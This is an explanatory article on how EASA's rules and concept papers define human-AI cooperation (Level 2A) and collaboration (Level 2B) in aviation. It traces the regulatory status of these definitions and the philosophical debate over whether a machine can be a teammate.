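# Cooperation and teaming between humans and AI in aviation regulation

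## How aviation shares work between people and machines, and where the AI rules stand

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the European Union's aviation safety rules. It has drawn up a scale that classifies AI-based systems by their role and authority relative to the end user, the person who works with the system, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. Two of its levels cover systems that can decide and act alongside a person. In cooperation (Level 2A), the system helps the end user reach the end user's own goal. In collaboration (Level 2B), the two work towards a shared goal and can redivide the tasks as they go. No law yet requires anyone to apply either category. Both build on a decades-old division of labour between pilots, controllers and machines.

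### Pilots, controllers and autopilots

An airliner normally has two pilots. The captain is the pilot-in-command, who has final authority over the aircraft and is responsible for the safety of the flight. The co-pilot, or first officer, is also qualified to fly the aircraft and takes over if the captain cannot continue. On each flight, one of them, regardless of rank, is the pilot flying, who steers or manages the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who typically works the radio, reads the checklists, watches the instruments and speaks up when something looks wrong. They can swap these roles in a few seconds using set phrases, and the captain remains in command throughout. Level 2B would include a machine in this kind of task sharing.

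Authority in aviation depends on the subject of a decision as well as on rank. Air traffic controllers on the ground keep aircraft apart by giving pilots clearances (permission to take off, follow a route or land) and instructions on height, heading and speed. Controllers know about the surrounding traffic, while the crew knows the state of its own aircraft and the weather outside. A pilot must normally comply with a clearance, but may refuse one that the aircraft cannot safely follow and may deviate from one in an emergency.

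Conventional automation is mostly subordinate to all these people. An autopilot holds a height, heading or speed that the crew selects, or follows a route that the crew has loaded into the flight management computer, and on suitable runways it can land the aircraft. Engineers fixed in advance what it does in each mode, the crew picks the mode, and either pilot can disconnect it with a button. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) describes a long-standing assumption behind this arrangement, that people make the important decisions and machines help to execute them. Conventional automation already takes priority over a human instruction in one narrow case. When an airborne collision avoidance system issues a command to climb or descend, international rules require the pilots to follow it even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite.

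Engineers write the logic of an autopilot and check it against written requirements, whereas a machine learning model gets its behaviour largely from training data. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) gives this as one reason the usual assurance methods are hard to apply to AI, and adds that operators may trust such systems too much or too little. The agency's scale of AI levels covers only systems with an AI component. Concept Paper Issue 02, the 2024 EASA guidance that defines cooperation and collaboration, excludes rule-based algorithms that are already certified from the target of the agency's AI work. A conventional autopilot therefore has no AI level, even though it can steer an aircraft for hours.

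How well a person can supervise any of this depends on situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the concept this three-part form, and the parts can fail separately. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot flying had unintentionally deactivated automatic airspeed control and that the crew had not monitored the speed adequately. The falling speed was on their displays, but they misunderstood what the automation was doing and reacted too late to climb away. EASA uses the term "situation awareness" only for people and calls the machine's counterpart "situation representation".

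### The AI levels in outline

Issue 02 has three levels, each with two sub-levels. The 2026 conference paper adds a Level 0 below them. (It credits all four to EASA's AI Roadmap, although Issue 02 counts only three there.)

| Level | Short name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with an end user and without a link to decision-making |
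| 1 | Assistance | Supports the end user, who takes the decisions and carries out all the actions |
| 2 | Cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) | Can decide and act automatically, under the end user's oversight |
| 3 | Advanced automation | Decides and acts on its own authority, with an end user monitoring remotely (3A) or with none taking part (3B) |

Level 1 and Level 2 differ in who carries out a decision. A Level 1 system may recommend a diversion airport, but the pilot chooses it and flies there. A Level 2 system can select an action and implement it, while the end user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. EASA describes this as a partial release of authority to the system, which becomes full at Level 3. Issue 02 puts all of Level 2 under the heading "human-AI teaming", so the term there covers both cooperation and collaboration. Some other authors use it only for collaboration.

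EASA proposed the scale based on industry forecasts of future uses. Its levels follow the order in which most companies plan to introduce those uses: assisting functions, then teaming in the broad sense, then more autonomy for the machine. The scale reflects this planned timing as much as it classifies systems, so the order alone does not show that Levels 2A and 2B differ in kind.

An AI level also doesn't measure how dangerous a failure would be. Aviation handles that with assurance levels, which set how rigorously a developer must work. For airborne equipment, they run from A, where an error could contribute to the loss of the aircraft, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Under Issue 02, EASA will at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only in applications whose AI components contain nothing at level A or B, or at the corresponding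 levels for air traffic systems. For unsupervised learning, which works without labels, it will accept only level D. EASA's reasons are that there is little operational experience and that nobody has yet settled how an applicant could show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. For now, a Level 2 system may therefore have considerable authority only in functions where its errors would do limited harm.

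### From concept paper to binding law

The Basic Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, is the main European aviation law, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted. Under it, the European Commission adopts regulations that set out in detail what a pilot needs for a licence, how an airline must operate, and how a provider of air traffic services must run its centres. All these regulations bind the people and companies they address. EASA drafts many of the Commission's texts and submits them as Opinions, but it cannot enact them.

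EASA can use its own Decisions to adopt the technical material beneath these regulations, including specifications for products and equipment, acceptable means of compliance (AMC) and guidance material (GM). An AMC sets out one way to meet a rule, but companies may propose another. GM explains what a rule means. EASA's *AMC & GM to the Articles of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/20* (2025) is a typical non-binding companion to a binding Commission regulation, in this case on ground handling.

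A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) contains draft regulatory material on which EASA collects views before it issues an Opinion or a Decision, according to the agency's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*.

A concept paper has even less force. EASA says in Issue 02 that the paper is not definitive guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. But a concept paper can gain force in a single project through special conditions, which EASA can write when a design has novel features that the existing specifications do not cover. The applicant has to meet these conditions to get the certificate. In AI Roadmap 2.0, its May 2023 plan, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way.

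Issue 02 followed on 6 March 2024, the date that Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, gives. It extended a paper of December 2021, which had dealt with Level 1 only, and it introduced the split between cooperation and collaboration. Its technical scope is machine learning. The formal rulemaking task, RMT.0742, takes it as the starting point: the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, state that the work will build on Issue 02. Definitions in a paper that binds nobody are therefore the raw material for rules that will. The task has four parts:

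- a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation;
- generic AMC and GM to go with it;
- adaptations for the aviation domains that the EU's AI Act identifies;
- adaptations for other domains, such as aerodromes.

Seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks are on the list for amendment, among them those on air operations, pilot licences and controller licences.

The task's first product was NPA 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA's consultation page describes the draft as a new set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) lists the draft's main areas for data-driven AI as AI assurance, human factors and ethics. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the draft, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says the draft's subjects include the classification of AI systems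 and human-centred design. ECA, the European pilots' association, warns in the same article that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding.

Press reports overstate the draft's legal weight when they call it EASA's first AI regulations. EASA adopts detailed specifications by its own Decision. A second NPA is meant to carry the framework into each aviation domain, where the binding regulations are.

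Meanwhile, EASA continued its exploratory work, publishing Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), symbolic AI (systems that work from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 applications, including operations in which the end user is remote or absent. The agency is thus writing rules for assistance and teaming while it still explores more advanced applications.

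### Article 108 of the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies across industries, but it treats aviation separately. Article 108 amends the aviation Basic Regulation to require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it makes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components (roughly, parts that perform a safety function or whose failure would endanger people). Those requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight (Article 14).

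Article 108 places the duty on the Commission as rule-maker. The requirements will eventually reach aircraft manufacturers and airlines through the aviation rules, and the phrase "take into account" gives the Commission some room to decide what form they take there. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first proposal in response.

Article 108 of the AI Act originally covered the Commission's powers over airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an act of 8 July that simplifies the AI rules, widened it by adding a paragraph to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces that paragraph. The seven articles are the basis for rules on crew training, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers, so the areas previously left out mostly concerned the people who would work with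 the AI. Lawmakers presented the change as a technical correction, and it leaves aviation's existing certification and enforcement bodies in charge.

### Where things stood in December 2026

EASA had planned the second NPA for 2026, AIN reported, but on 10 September Ryan (2026) wrote in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it was still to come. Comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March, and the agency's rulemaking system showed the proposal as awaiting responses to them. No announcement of a second NPA, or of a decision on the first, had surfaced by early December. The concept paper was also outstanding, and on 5 December EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still offered only "Proposed Issue 3".

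Roadmap 2.0, Concept Paper Issue 02, Proposed Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07 are not binding, except in a project where EASA turns part of a concept paper into a special condition. The Basic Regulation, the Commission's existing aviation regulations and the AI Act are binding, but EASA has not finished fitting the AI framework into the aviation regulations.

No public report shows that EASA has certified a Level 1 or Level 2 system. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* forecast the first applications within twelve months, beginning with runway overrun alerting, which warns a crew that the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, and then traffic detection. In July 2026, Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d'Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* reported that an overrun alerting system on Embraer's E-Jet E2 airliners had received a European certificate.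 However, manufacturers have built such systems with conventional software for years, so the certificate is not evidence of an AI approval. EASA may have approved an AI system without a public announcement, but a manufacturer would probably publicize the first such approval.

The products now on show also rank low on the scale. At its AI Days in Cologne in September 2026, EASA presented ten finalists from fifty entries in a competition for aviation AI. One of them, FOR-DEC AI from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, helps a crew organise information, compare options and spot uncertainty. "The pilot remains the decision-maker", the company says in a statement quoted by Ryan, and that description would place the system at Level 1. Issue 02 includes an example of a machine that works as a pilot's teammate, called Proxima, which EASA labels a "virtual use case".

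## What the regulator means by cooperation and collaboration

Section B.6.4 of Concept Paper Issue 02 gives EASA's full definitions of cooperation and collaboration. They cover the goal, the division of tasks, situation awareness, communication and working style.

| | Cooperation (Level 2A) | Collaboration (Level 2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose goal | The end user's own goal, which the system helps the user reach | A predefined goal that the end user and the system share |
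| Division of tasks | Follows a predefined pattern | The end user and the system can readjust it in real time, along with their strategy |
| Situation awareness | Cooperation does not imply that the two share it | The system must be capable of sharing it |
| Communication | "Not a paramount capability", though the system gives feedback on its decisions and actions | "Paramount", because the two need each other's information to reach the goal |
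| Working style | Directive | Co-constructive |

The clauses on awareness and communication set minimum requirements for collaboration but do not restrict cooperation. A Level 2A system could display everything it has computed about the flight and still count as cooperating. It should also give end users feedback early enough for them to double-check or veto its next action. In one of EASA's examples, the crew should know before a system lowers the landing gear, because extended gear changes how the aircraft performs.

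EASA does not explain "directive" or "co-constructive" in section B.6.4. "Directive" fits the paper's classification table, which describes decisions at Level 2A as "directed" by the end user, so it concerns decision authority. A later design objective, under which the person and the system compare their solutions and settle on one, comes closest to explaining "co-constructive". In the awareness clause, EASA uses "shared situation awareness" for both members because it is easier to read, though it acknowledges that machines have only a situation representation.

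### Whose goal the system serves

EASA writes in section B.6.4 that the system's capabilities differ between cooperation and collaboration because they "are designed to achieve different goals". This sentence contrasts the two kinds of arrangement, not the system and its user. But its wording makes the definitions easier to misread as saying that the person and the system pursue separate goals in cooperation and merge them in collaboration.

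The definition of cooperation mentions only one goal, the end user's. EASA likewise asks the applicant, the company seeking approval, to list the goals and high-level tasks that each end user will carry out with the system, but it does not ask for any goals of the system's own. In conflict detection and resolution in air traffic management, which the paper gives as an example of Level 2A, the controller's goal is to keep aircraft safely apart. The system serves that goal by finding pairs of aircraft that will come too close and working out how to separate them.

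The goals are still distinct in one sense. A cooperating system has a target in the engineering sense, such as a speed to hold, which is narrower than the user's purpose. The system can meet its target while the user misses the goal, as it might if it held the selected speed perfectly on an approach that was far too high. EASA uses the word "goal" loosely at one point, where it recommends that an explanation include the underlying goal of the system's action or decision. Different users' goals can also diverge, which is presumably why the applicant lists them user by user. "Distinct goals" is therefore an acceptable description of cooperation if it refers to a user's purpose and a machine's narrower target, but it is misleading if it suggests that the two compete.

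EASA defines a goal, for both cooperation and collaboration, as a "predefined higher-level purpose" towards which the joint work is directed. A pilot and a collaborating system can change their strategy and swap tasks during a flight, but they do not decide together what to pursue, because the applicant has already documented it. EASA's main example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. The pilot and this system share goals in the sense that the applicant has written down a common set for them, whether or not a machine can share a goal in any fuller sense.

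The goal alone is therefore a weak test of whether a system cooperates or collaborates. A pilot's own goal on a descent is to bring the aircraft down safely and on profile, and a goal shared with the system would be worded almost identically, so an applicant could describe the same equipment either way. The division of tasks gives an assessor firmer evidence.

### Goals, tasks and who holds them

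EASA divides the joint work into three layers: the goal, high-level tasks, and tasks. A high-level task is a cluster of tasks that contribute to the goal, taken at the highest level at which the person and the system interact. Each task is a "discrete and complete" activity. The end user and the system can each hold several tasks at once, but they cannot both hold the same task at the same time. EASA's list of principles mentions that a task can pass from the user to the system, but not the reverse, which real-time reallocation would also need.

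The AI level depends on the middle layer. EASA warns applicants against dividing a system into small functions when they classify it, because users are not meant to supervise some of those functions. For example, a system that manages speed may adjust the engines many times a minute without the pilot checking each adjustment. It could look like a Level 3 system if judged on those adjustments alone, but it belongs at Level 2 because the pilot oversees the high-level task of descending the aircraft throughout.

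Two further terms describe how tasks are divided between the end user and the system. The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that either may hold, and the allocation pattern is the set that each holds at a particular time. EASA gives the example of a system that manages altitude. Its scheme could include moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending or retracting the flaps, setting a reference altitude, engaging the autopilot and setting thrust, but would include no function unrelated to altitude. Within this scheme, the system's pattern in the cruise might consist only of monitoring and managing speed to hold altitude. In the initial climb, the pattern might extend to flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed.

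The scheme is fixed at both levels. The pattern is predefined in cooperation and dynamic in collaboration.

The division of tasks can be "predefined" and still vary during a flight. A cooperating system could have a great deal to do in the climb and very little in the cruise, as long as its designers settled both patterns and the switch between them beforehand. In collaboration, the pattern can change for a reason that comes up during the flight. In EASA's examples, a pilot might tell the system to handle communications for the rest of the flight, or ask it to run a single check while the pilot is busy on the radio. The relevant design objective calls for a system that can modify the pattern "and/or" accept a modification, so a system that only accepted the pilot's changes would apparently meet it.

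Even a dynamic pattern has limits set in advance. A system whose scheme covers only altitude cannot take over the radio, however busy the pilot is. EASA expects the applicant to ensure that the system can access the data it needs for "each potential allocation pattern", which implies that the developers have worked out, at least roughly, which patterns could arise. EASA expects developers to define the roles and tasks for a collaborating system, whereas two human pilots divide their work according to the airline's procedures and can adapt as they go.

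The distinction between predefined and dynamic patterns is therefore unclear in some cases. A Level 2A system could switch automatically among dozens of patterns according to the weather, the traffic or the phase of flight, while a Level 2B system could give the pilot only a handful to choose from. EASA gives no threshold for separating the two. Its definitions suggest that an arrangement is cooperation if the designers fully specified how it changes, and collaboration if the pilot and the system can settle a change between them in flight. A simple mode switch on the instrument panel is hard to classify because the pilot chooses when to use it but the designers chose everything else.

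The paper uses the two terms inconsistently. One objective is for applicants to document the task allocation "pattern" as part of their description of how the system will operate, but the accompanying advice on how to comply refers to the allocation "scheme". This matters little for a cooperating system, because its patterns are all known in advance. For a collaborating system, no single pattern describes the operation, so the applicant is left unsure what to submit. It would be sensible to document the whole scheme and the range of patterns it allows.

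### One descent, arranged two ways

In EASA's worked example of collaboration, the goal is "manage flight profile", where the profile is the aircraft's planned path in height and speed. One high-level task under that goal is to descend the aircraft. The system is responsible for speed, which it controls with the throttles and the airbrakes (panels that add drag). The pilot is responsible for attitude, the angle of the nose and wings relative to the horizon, and for trim, which lets the aircraft hold an attitude without constant pressure on the controls. The pilot does not interfere with the throttles, though this presumably applies only in normal operation, since the end user can override any Level 2 system.

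The pilot's and the system's tasks constantly affect each other. When the pilot lowers the nose to descend more steeply, the aircraft speeds up unless the system reduces thrust or extends the airbrakes. If the system slows the aircraft, the pilot has to adjust the attitude to stay on the path. With the tasks divided this way, neither can fly the profile alone, so it is natural to describe the goal as shared.

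However, the system in the example controls speed and the pilot controls attitude and trim throughout the descent, with no task passing between them. Many airliners already have an autothrottle, a conventional device that can hold a selected speed while the pilot flies by hand. It divides the work of a descent in much the same way, but no one would call it a collaborator. EASA's system would be at Level 2B because of what it could do if the descent stopped going to plan, but the example doesn't describe this.

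The table applies EASA's definitions of cooperation and collaboration to an example. Partway through a descent, a controller tells the crew to cross the next waypoint 3,000 feet lower than planned, so the aircraft has to descend faster. Both arrangements start with the same division of tasks.

| | Descent as cooperation | Descent as collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Throttles and airbrakes at the start | System | System |
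| Attitude and trim at the start | Pilot | Pilot |
| What the system works towards | The target speed, in support of the pilot's descent | The flight profile, as a goal it shares with the pilot |
| The airbrakes are fully out and the aircraft is still too high | At a minimum, the system reports what it is doing with speed and airbrakes, and the pilot makes a new plan | The system can warn that the plan will miss the new height and propose another, such as asking the controller for a longer route |
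| The pilot has to deal with something else | The pilot can use only the handovers that the designers built in | The pilot can hand attitude and trim to the system on the spot, if the allocation scheme includes them |

Changing the descent from collaboration to cooperation does not alter the equipment, the initial division of tasks or the pilot's power to override. The pilot alone becomes responsible for judging whether the descent as a whole is working. The system needs to communicate less because its tasks no longer depend on a shared understanding of the descent profile. The division of tasks also becomes fixed, except where the designers provided for changes.

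On an uneventful flight, an observer in the cockpit might see no difference between cooperation and collaboration. EASA treats the AI level as static and bases it on the highest capability the system offers, whereas an automation level can rise and fall during a flight. A system built for collaboration therefore stays at Level 2B even on a flight in which nobody reallocates tasks, and the applicant has to meet the Level 2B objectives for it.

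### A second definition of collaboration

Issue 02 defines cooperation and collaboration again in section C.4.2, at the start of its guidance on human-AI teaming, a term that here covers both. The two definitions of cooperation are nearly identical, except that section C.4.2 says cooperation does not involve a "shared vision", instead of shared situation awareness as in section B.6.4. The definitions of collaboration differ more seriously. In section B.6.4 the end user and the system work jointly towards a "predefined shared goal", whereas in section C.4.2 they work towards a common goal "(or work individually on a defined goal)".

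Read literally, the words in brackets remove the shared goal that is supposed to distinguish collaboration from cooperation. If a system can collaborate while working alone on a goal that nobody else shares, then only communication, shared awareness and reallocation separate Level 2B from Level 2A.

EASA seems to have left the old wording in section C.4.2 by oversight. The draft of the paper, Proposed Issue 02, which EASA published on 24 February 2023, also had the common goal and the same words in brackets in its definition in section B.6.4. In the final version of March 2024, EASA replaced them in that section with the predefined shared goal. The revised definition is the better guide to what the agency meant because the change was deliberate.

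The words in brackets may also be a clumsy description of something that does belong in collaboration. Under another design objective, EASA describes a way of collaborating in which the person and the system "work individually on allocated task(s)" and then share their solutions for agreement. A pilot and a system might each look for a diversion airport and then compare their choices. They work separately at first, but their tasks serve the same goal. If "goal" in section C.4.2 means "task", the two definitions agree.

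Other edits between the draft and the final version point towards a sharper separation between cooperation and collaboration. In EASA's draft, teaming in general "involves" a shared understanding of goals, roles and processes, subject to the maturity of the system. In the final text it "may involve" one, which suits a category that includes cooperation. The final version also places the passages on goals, tasks, schemes and patterns, including the descent example, between the definitions and the list of capabilities the system would need, which were adjacent in the draft. EASA cut a phrase saying that the members of a collaboration communicate "to share ideas and expectations", and added a note that machines have a situation representation instead of awareness. The final definition describes the machine in slightly less human terms, although elsewhere in the paper the system still has to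 negotiate and argue its case.

### What "teaming" covers

EASA writes in section C.4.2 that "in this paper" human-AI teaming covers both cooperation and collaboration, so it seems to have known that this broad use was a choice. Readers used to the narrower sense, collaboration alone, can easily misread the term. For example, human-AI teaming requires shared situation awareness at Level 2B, but not across Level 2 as a whole.

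The broad sense was still in use when EASA opened the consultation on NPA 2025-07. AIN quotes the agency as preparing the industry for requirements on "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming". *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, Unmanned Airspace's report on the same announcement, uses human-AI teaming as the name of Level 2. EASA's later texts use a different name for that level.

| Text | Date | Name for Level 2 as a whole |
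|---|---|---|
| Proposed Issue 02, by EASA | February 2023 | "Human-machine collaboration", "human-machine teaming" and "human/machine teaming", in different places |
| Issue 02, by EASA | March 2024 | "Human-AI teaming" |
| Announcement of NPA 2025-07, as reported by Unmanned Airspace | November 2025 | "Human-AI teaming" |
| Announcement of Proposed Issue 03, by EASA | June 2026 | "Human-AI cooperation and collaboration" |
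| Conference paper, by EASA | September 2026 | "Human-AI cooperation or collaboration" |

The 2023 draft was the most confusing of these because it used "collaboration" for both the whole level and one half of it. This double use continued after the draft. In Halldale's trade article, Andrew Mitchell of FTE Jerez lists Level 2 as "human-AI collaboration" and then divides it into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). Readers who see the word in a discussion of EASA's levels therefore have to check which meaning is intended.

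By 2026, EASA was naming the level after its two halves, which removes that ambiguity. The announcement of Proposed Issue 03 uses the new name for the content of Issue 02, which had called it "human-AI teaming". The September conference paper mentions teaming only once, as a concept on which Issue 02 gave guidance. EASA could now want to keep "teaming" for collaboration, but it could equally have preferred a more literal label. EASA does not redefine the word in either text, so its own statements support only the broad definition from 2024.

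## Whether a machine can share a goal

Under EASA's definition, a collaborating system works with its end user towards a shared goal. Some researchers doubt that software can share a goal with anyone, and the US aviation regulator tells designers to avoid the word "teaming". The disagreement is partly about what machines can do and partly about what sharing a goal means. Researchers first approached the second question by studying people.

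### Earlier research on working together

In the 1990s, researchers on learning distinguished cooperation from collaboration much as EASA does now. In *The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving*, Roschelle and Teasley (1995) called problem solving cooperative when participants divide the work and each takes responsibility for a portion, and collaborative when they solve the problem together in a "continued attempt to construct and maintain a shared conception of a problem".

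Roschelle and Teasley give the example of two 15-year-olds, Gary and Sam, sharing a computer. A ball moved across one window, and the boys had to make a particle in another window move the same way by adjusting its velocity and acceleration arrows. Nobody told them what counted as "the same", and the program did not show whether an attempt was correct, so they had to agree on what success meant while they searched for a solution. Roschelle and Teasley say that such partners build a "Joint Problem Space", a shared body of knowledge that connects the goals, the current state of the problem and the available actions. The partners add to it in conversation and repair it when they find they have understood something differently. This pair was among the most collaborative the researchers had studied, so the case does not show how common such close collaboration is.

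*What do you mean by 'collaborative learning'?* (Dillenbourg, 1999) illustrates the difference between cooperation and collaboration with two architects who have to value two houses. The architects cooperate if each values one house and they compare figures afterwards. If they work on the valuation together, and one's suggestion to start from the basement leads the other to measure room by room, they collaborate, because the exchange changes how the other works. Some of EASA's phrases closely resemble those in this earlier research.

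| EASA's wording | Closest earlier idea |
|---|---|
| Cooperation follows a "predefined task allocation pattern" | A fairly fixed division of labour, usually explicit at the outset (Dillenbourg) |
| Cooperation is "directive" | A hierarchy, in which one partner can impose a view by authority (Dillenbourg) |
| Collaboration can readjust task allocation "in real time" | Roles that may shift every few minutes (Dillenbourg) |
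| Collaboration solves a problem through a "co-constructive approach" | Partners who construct a shared conception of the problem (Roschelle and Teasley) |

The distinction may have reached EASA from this literature, perhaps through human-factors research. But EASA cites no source for its definitions in section B.6.4, and the resemblance alone does not confirm the link. Researchers themselves had not settled the terms. Dillenbourg reports that the twenty or so scholars in his working group did not agree on a definition of collaborative learning and did not try to.

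Dillenbourg argues that partners can fix a shared goal only partly at the start and have to negotiate the rest, even when an outsider has set the goal. In his example, two nurses and a physician were studying for the same degree but expected different things from their joint project, because what they learned would affect their professions differently. EASA's predefined goal does not allow for this negotiation. Roschelle and Teasley would probably classify even Level 2B as cooperation, because only one partner holds each task at a time.

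Shared goals and flexible roles do not always go together. Downes, in a web note also titled *What do you mean by 'collaborative learning'?*, objects that Dillenbourg would have to call an assembly line cooperative, although its workers share the intent to make a specific product. EASA's definitions have the same problem, because they pair a shared goal with a changeable division of tasks and do not clearly cover a system with a shared goal but a fixed division of tasks.

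The French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc studied how people work with machines in changing situations, such as flying and air traffic control. In *Towards a cognitive approach to human–machine cooperation in dynamic situations* (2001), he argues that two agents cooperate if they meet two minimum conditions. First, each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures. Second, each tries to manage that interference to make the other's activity, or any common task, easier. *Cooperation between drivers and automation*, a later paper Hoc co-wrote, applies this to cars. The driver and the automation pursue their own goals while trying to help with a common task. Their interference can be useful, as when each checks the other, or harmful, as when they conflict.

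Hoc's definition of "cooperation" is broader than EASA's. It attributes goals to the machine, which EASA's definition of Level 2A does not, and it doesn't require a common goal. Much of the engineering literature doesn't distinguish cooperation from collaboration. In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019) note that authors often use the two words as synonyms. They avoid "collaboration" because it has negative connotations in Dutch and German.

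### Bratman's three conditions

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), asked what distinguishes people who do something together from people who merely do it side by side. His answer was mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity, and commitment to mutual support. He was writing about humans, and EASA does not require a system to meet his conditions, but they are a demanding standard for what "shared" could mean at Level 2B.

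Mutual responsiveness means that each participant tries to respond to the other's intentions and actions, and knows that the other is trying to do the same. In EASA's descent example, the system adjusts thrust when the pilot lowers the nose. A conventional autothrottle does this too, but it responds to airspeed and has no information about the pilot's intentions. A Level 2B system would have to go further, for example by using the pilot's earlier inputs to predict that the aircraft is about to level off. It is harder to meet the requirement that each knows about the other's efforts. Engineers could give the system a model of the pilot that includes the pilot's likely reactions to the system. Whether such a model counts as knowledge is open to dispute, but it would support the same adjustments as knowledge would.

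Bratman also describes "prepackaged cooperation", in which people agree on their parts beforehand and then carry them out without responding to each other. He does not count this as fully shared cooperative activity. The term fairly describes the simplest Level 2A arrangement, except that the designers, rather than the participants, agree on the parts.

Commitment to the joint activity requires each participant to intend that they do it together, though perhaps for different reasons. One pilot may fly for the pay and the other for pleasure. For Bratman, an intention, unlike a mere wish, settles a question, guides further planning and rules out conflicting options. Software can do something similar by keeping a target, working out steps towards it and discarding steps that would miss it. Intending to act together is more difficult for software. If a system would manage the flight profile equally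 well by locking the pilot out, it is directed at the profile and not at managing it with the pilot. A designer could make the pilot's participation part of the target, but the system would not have agreed to anything. An employee may also be given a goal, but can understand it, accept it or resign.

Bratman illustrates the third commitment, to mutual support, with two singers who lack it. Both want to perform a duet, but neither would help if the other stumbled. For a cockpit system, support might mean detecting that the pilot is struggling to hold the attitude and offering to take over. A Level 2B system that only accepted the pilot's changes to the division of tasks would fail this condition, because it would do nothing for a pilot who was too busy to ask.

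A well-designed system could thus behave in the ways that responsiveness and support require. It would differ most from a human partner in commitment, because Bratman requires an intention to act together, while EASA requires only that the system work towards a goal the applicant has written down.

### The case for a machine teammate

Gary Klein and colleagues turned ideas like these into engineering requirements in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (2004). They begin with a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken commitment to work towards shared goals and prevent coordination from breaking down. A machine team player must also be predictable and open to direction. It has to make its status and intentions visible, interpret those of its partners, negotiate goals, help manage attention, and limit the effort needed to coordinate.

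During an Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether a staff member had noticed it, so he telephoned to check. A cockpit system that displays a warning has the same problem. It would need evidence that the pilot has noticed the warning before it could treat the information as shared.

With such requirements, the argument that a machine can be a teammate runs roughly as follows:

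1. A team consists of members whose work depends on one another's and serves a common goal.
2. Membership depends on what a member contributes to that work, including how it coordinates with the others, and not on whether it has feelings or a human mind.
3. Engineers can build a machine that contributes and coordinates in these ways.
4. A machine can therefore be a member of a team.

Few people would dispute this as a minimum description of a team. The claim that contribution is enough for membership is more controversial. One argument for it is that people work closely with animals that have only a limited understanding of the task. A search dog may be looking for a reward while its handler is looking for a survivor, yet the handler depends on the dog, adapts to it and might well call it a partner. An argument against it is that the handler does not expect the dog to know what the search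 is for.

Engineers already know how to make a system predictable and easy to direct in a narrow task. Negotiating a goal is harder, but EASA does not require it. A Level 2B system could therefore meet EASA's definition without being a team player in Klein's sense.

A third option is to treat membership as a matter of degree. Flemisch and colleagues imagine two people carrying a table, then replace one of them with a wagon. Nobody would say that the wagon controls the movement. But if the wagon senses obstacles and acts to keep the table from hitting them, Flemisch and colleagues would say that the person and the machine share control. They treat cooperativeness as a cluster of attributes, and a machine can have some of them without the others. The attributes include compatible goals, mutual predictability, handing over tasks and a way to settle conflicts.

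### The case for a tool

In *Can robots be teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued that machines cannot meet the requirements of team membership. They compared robots with the good team members described in research on human teams. They concluded that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people cannot trust robots as teammates without these qualities. They recommended designing robots to complement people rather than imitate them.

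AI systems have since become far better at conversation and at explaining a plan, so a list of what robots could not do in 2007 is a weak guide to what they can do now. The point about trust holds up better. A first officer who agrees to watch the altitude puts a reputation and a licence at risk, while software can be reliable without having anything to lose. The usual reply is that pilots rely on instruments every day without thinking them loyal, and that Klein's predictability involves the same kind of reliance. Accepting this reply means giving up part of the comparison with human teammates.

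Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who works on human-computer interaction, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that the teammate metaphor leads designers to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better, such as searching large stores of data, sensing what people cannot and displaying a lot of information at once. He prefers "supertools", which amplify what people can do and leave them in control. He accepts high levels of automation, so he could approve of most of what a Level 2B system does and still object to presenting it as a partner.

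The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), EASA's American counterpart, raises the objection on safety grounds. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* includes the principle "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human." The agency gives two main reasons. Human-centred language can blur who is responsible for safe operation, since the designer, not the system, must answer for whether the system meets its requirements. It can also mislead pilots about failures. A pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would, but its modes and malfunctions are notably different.

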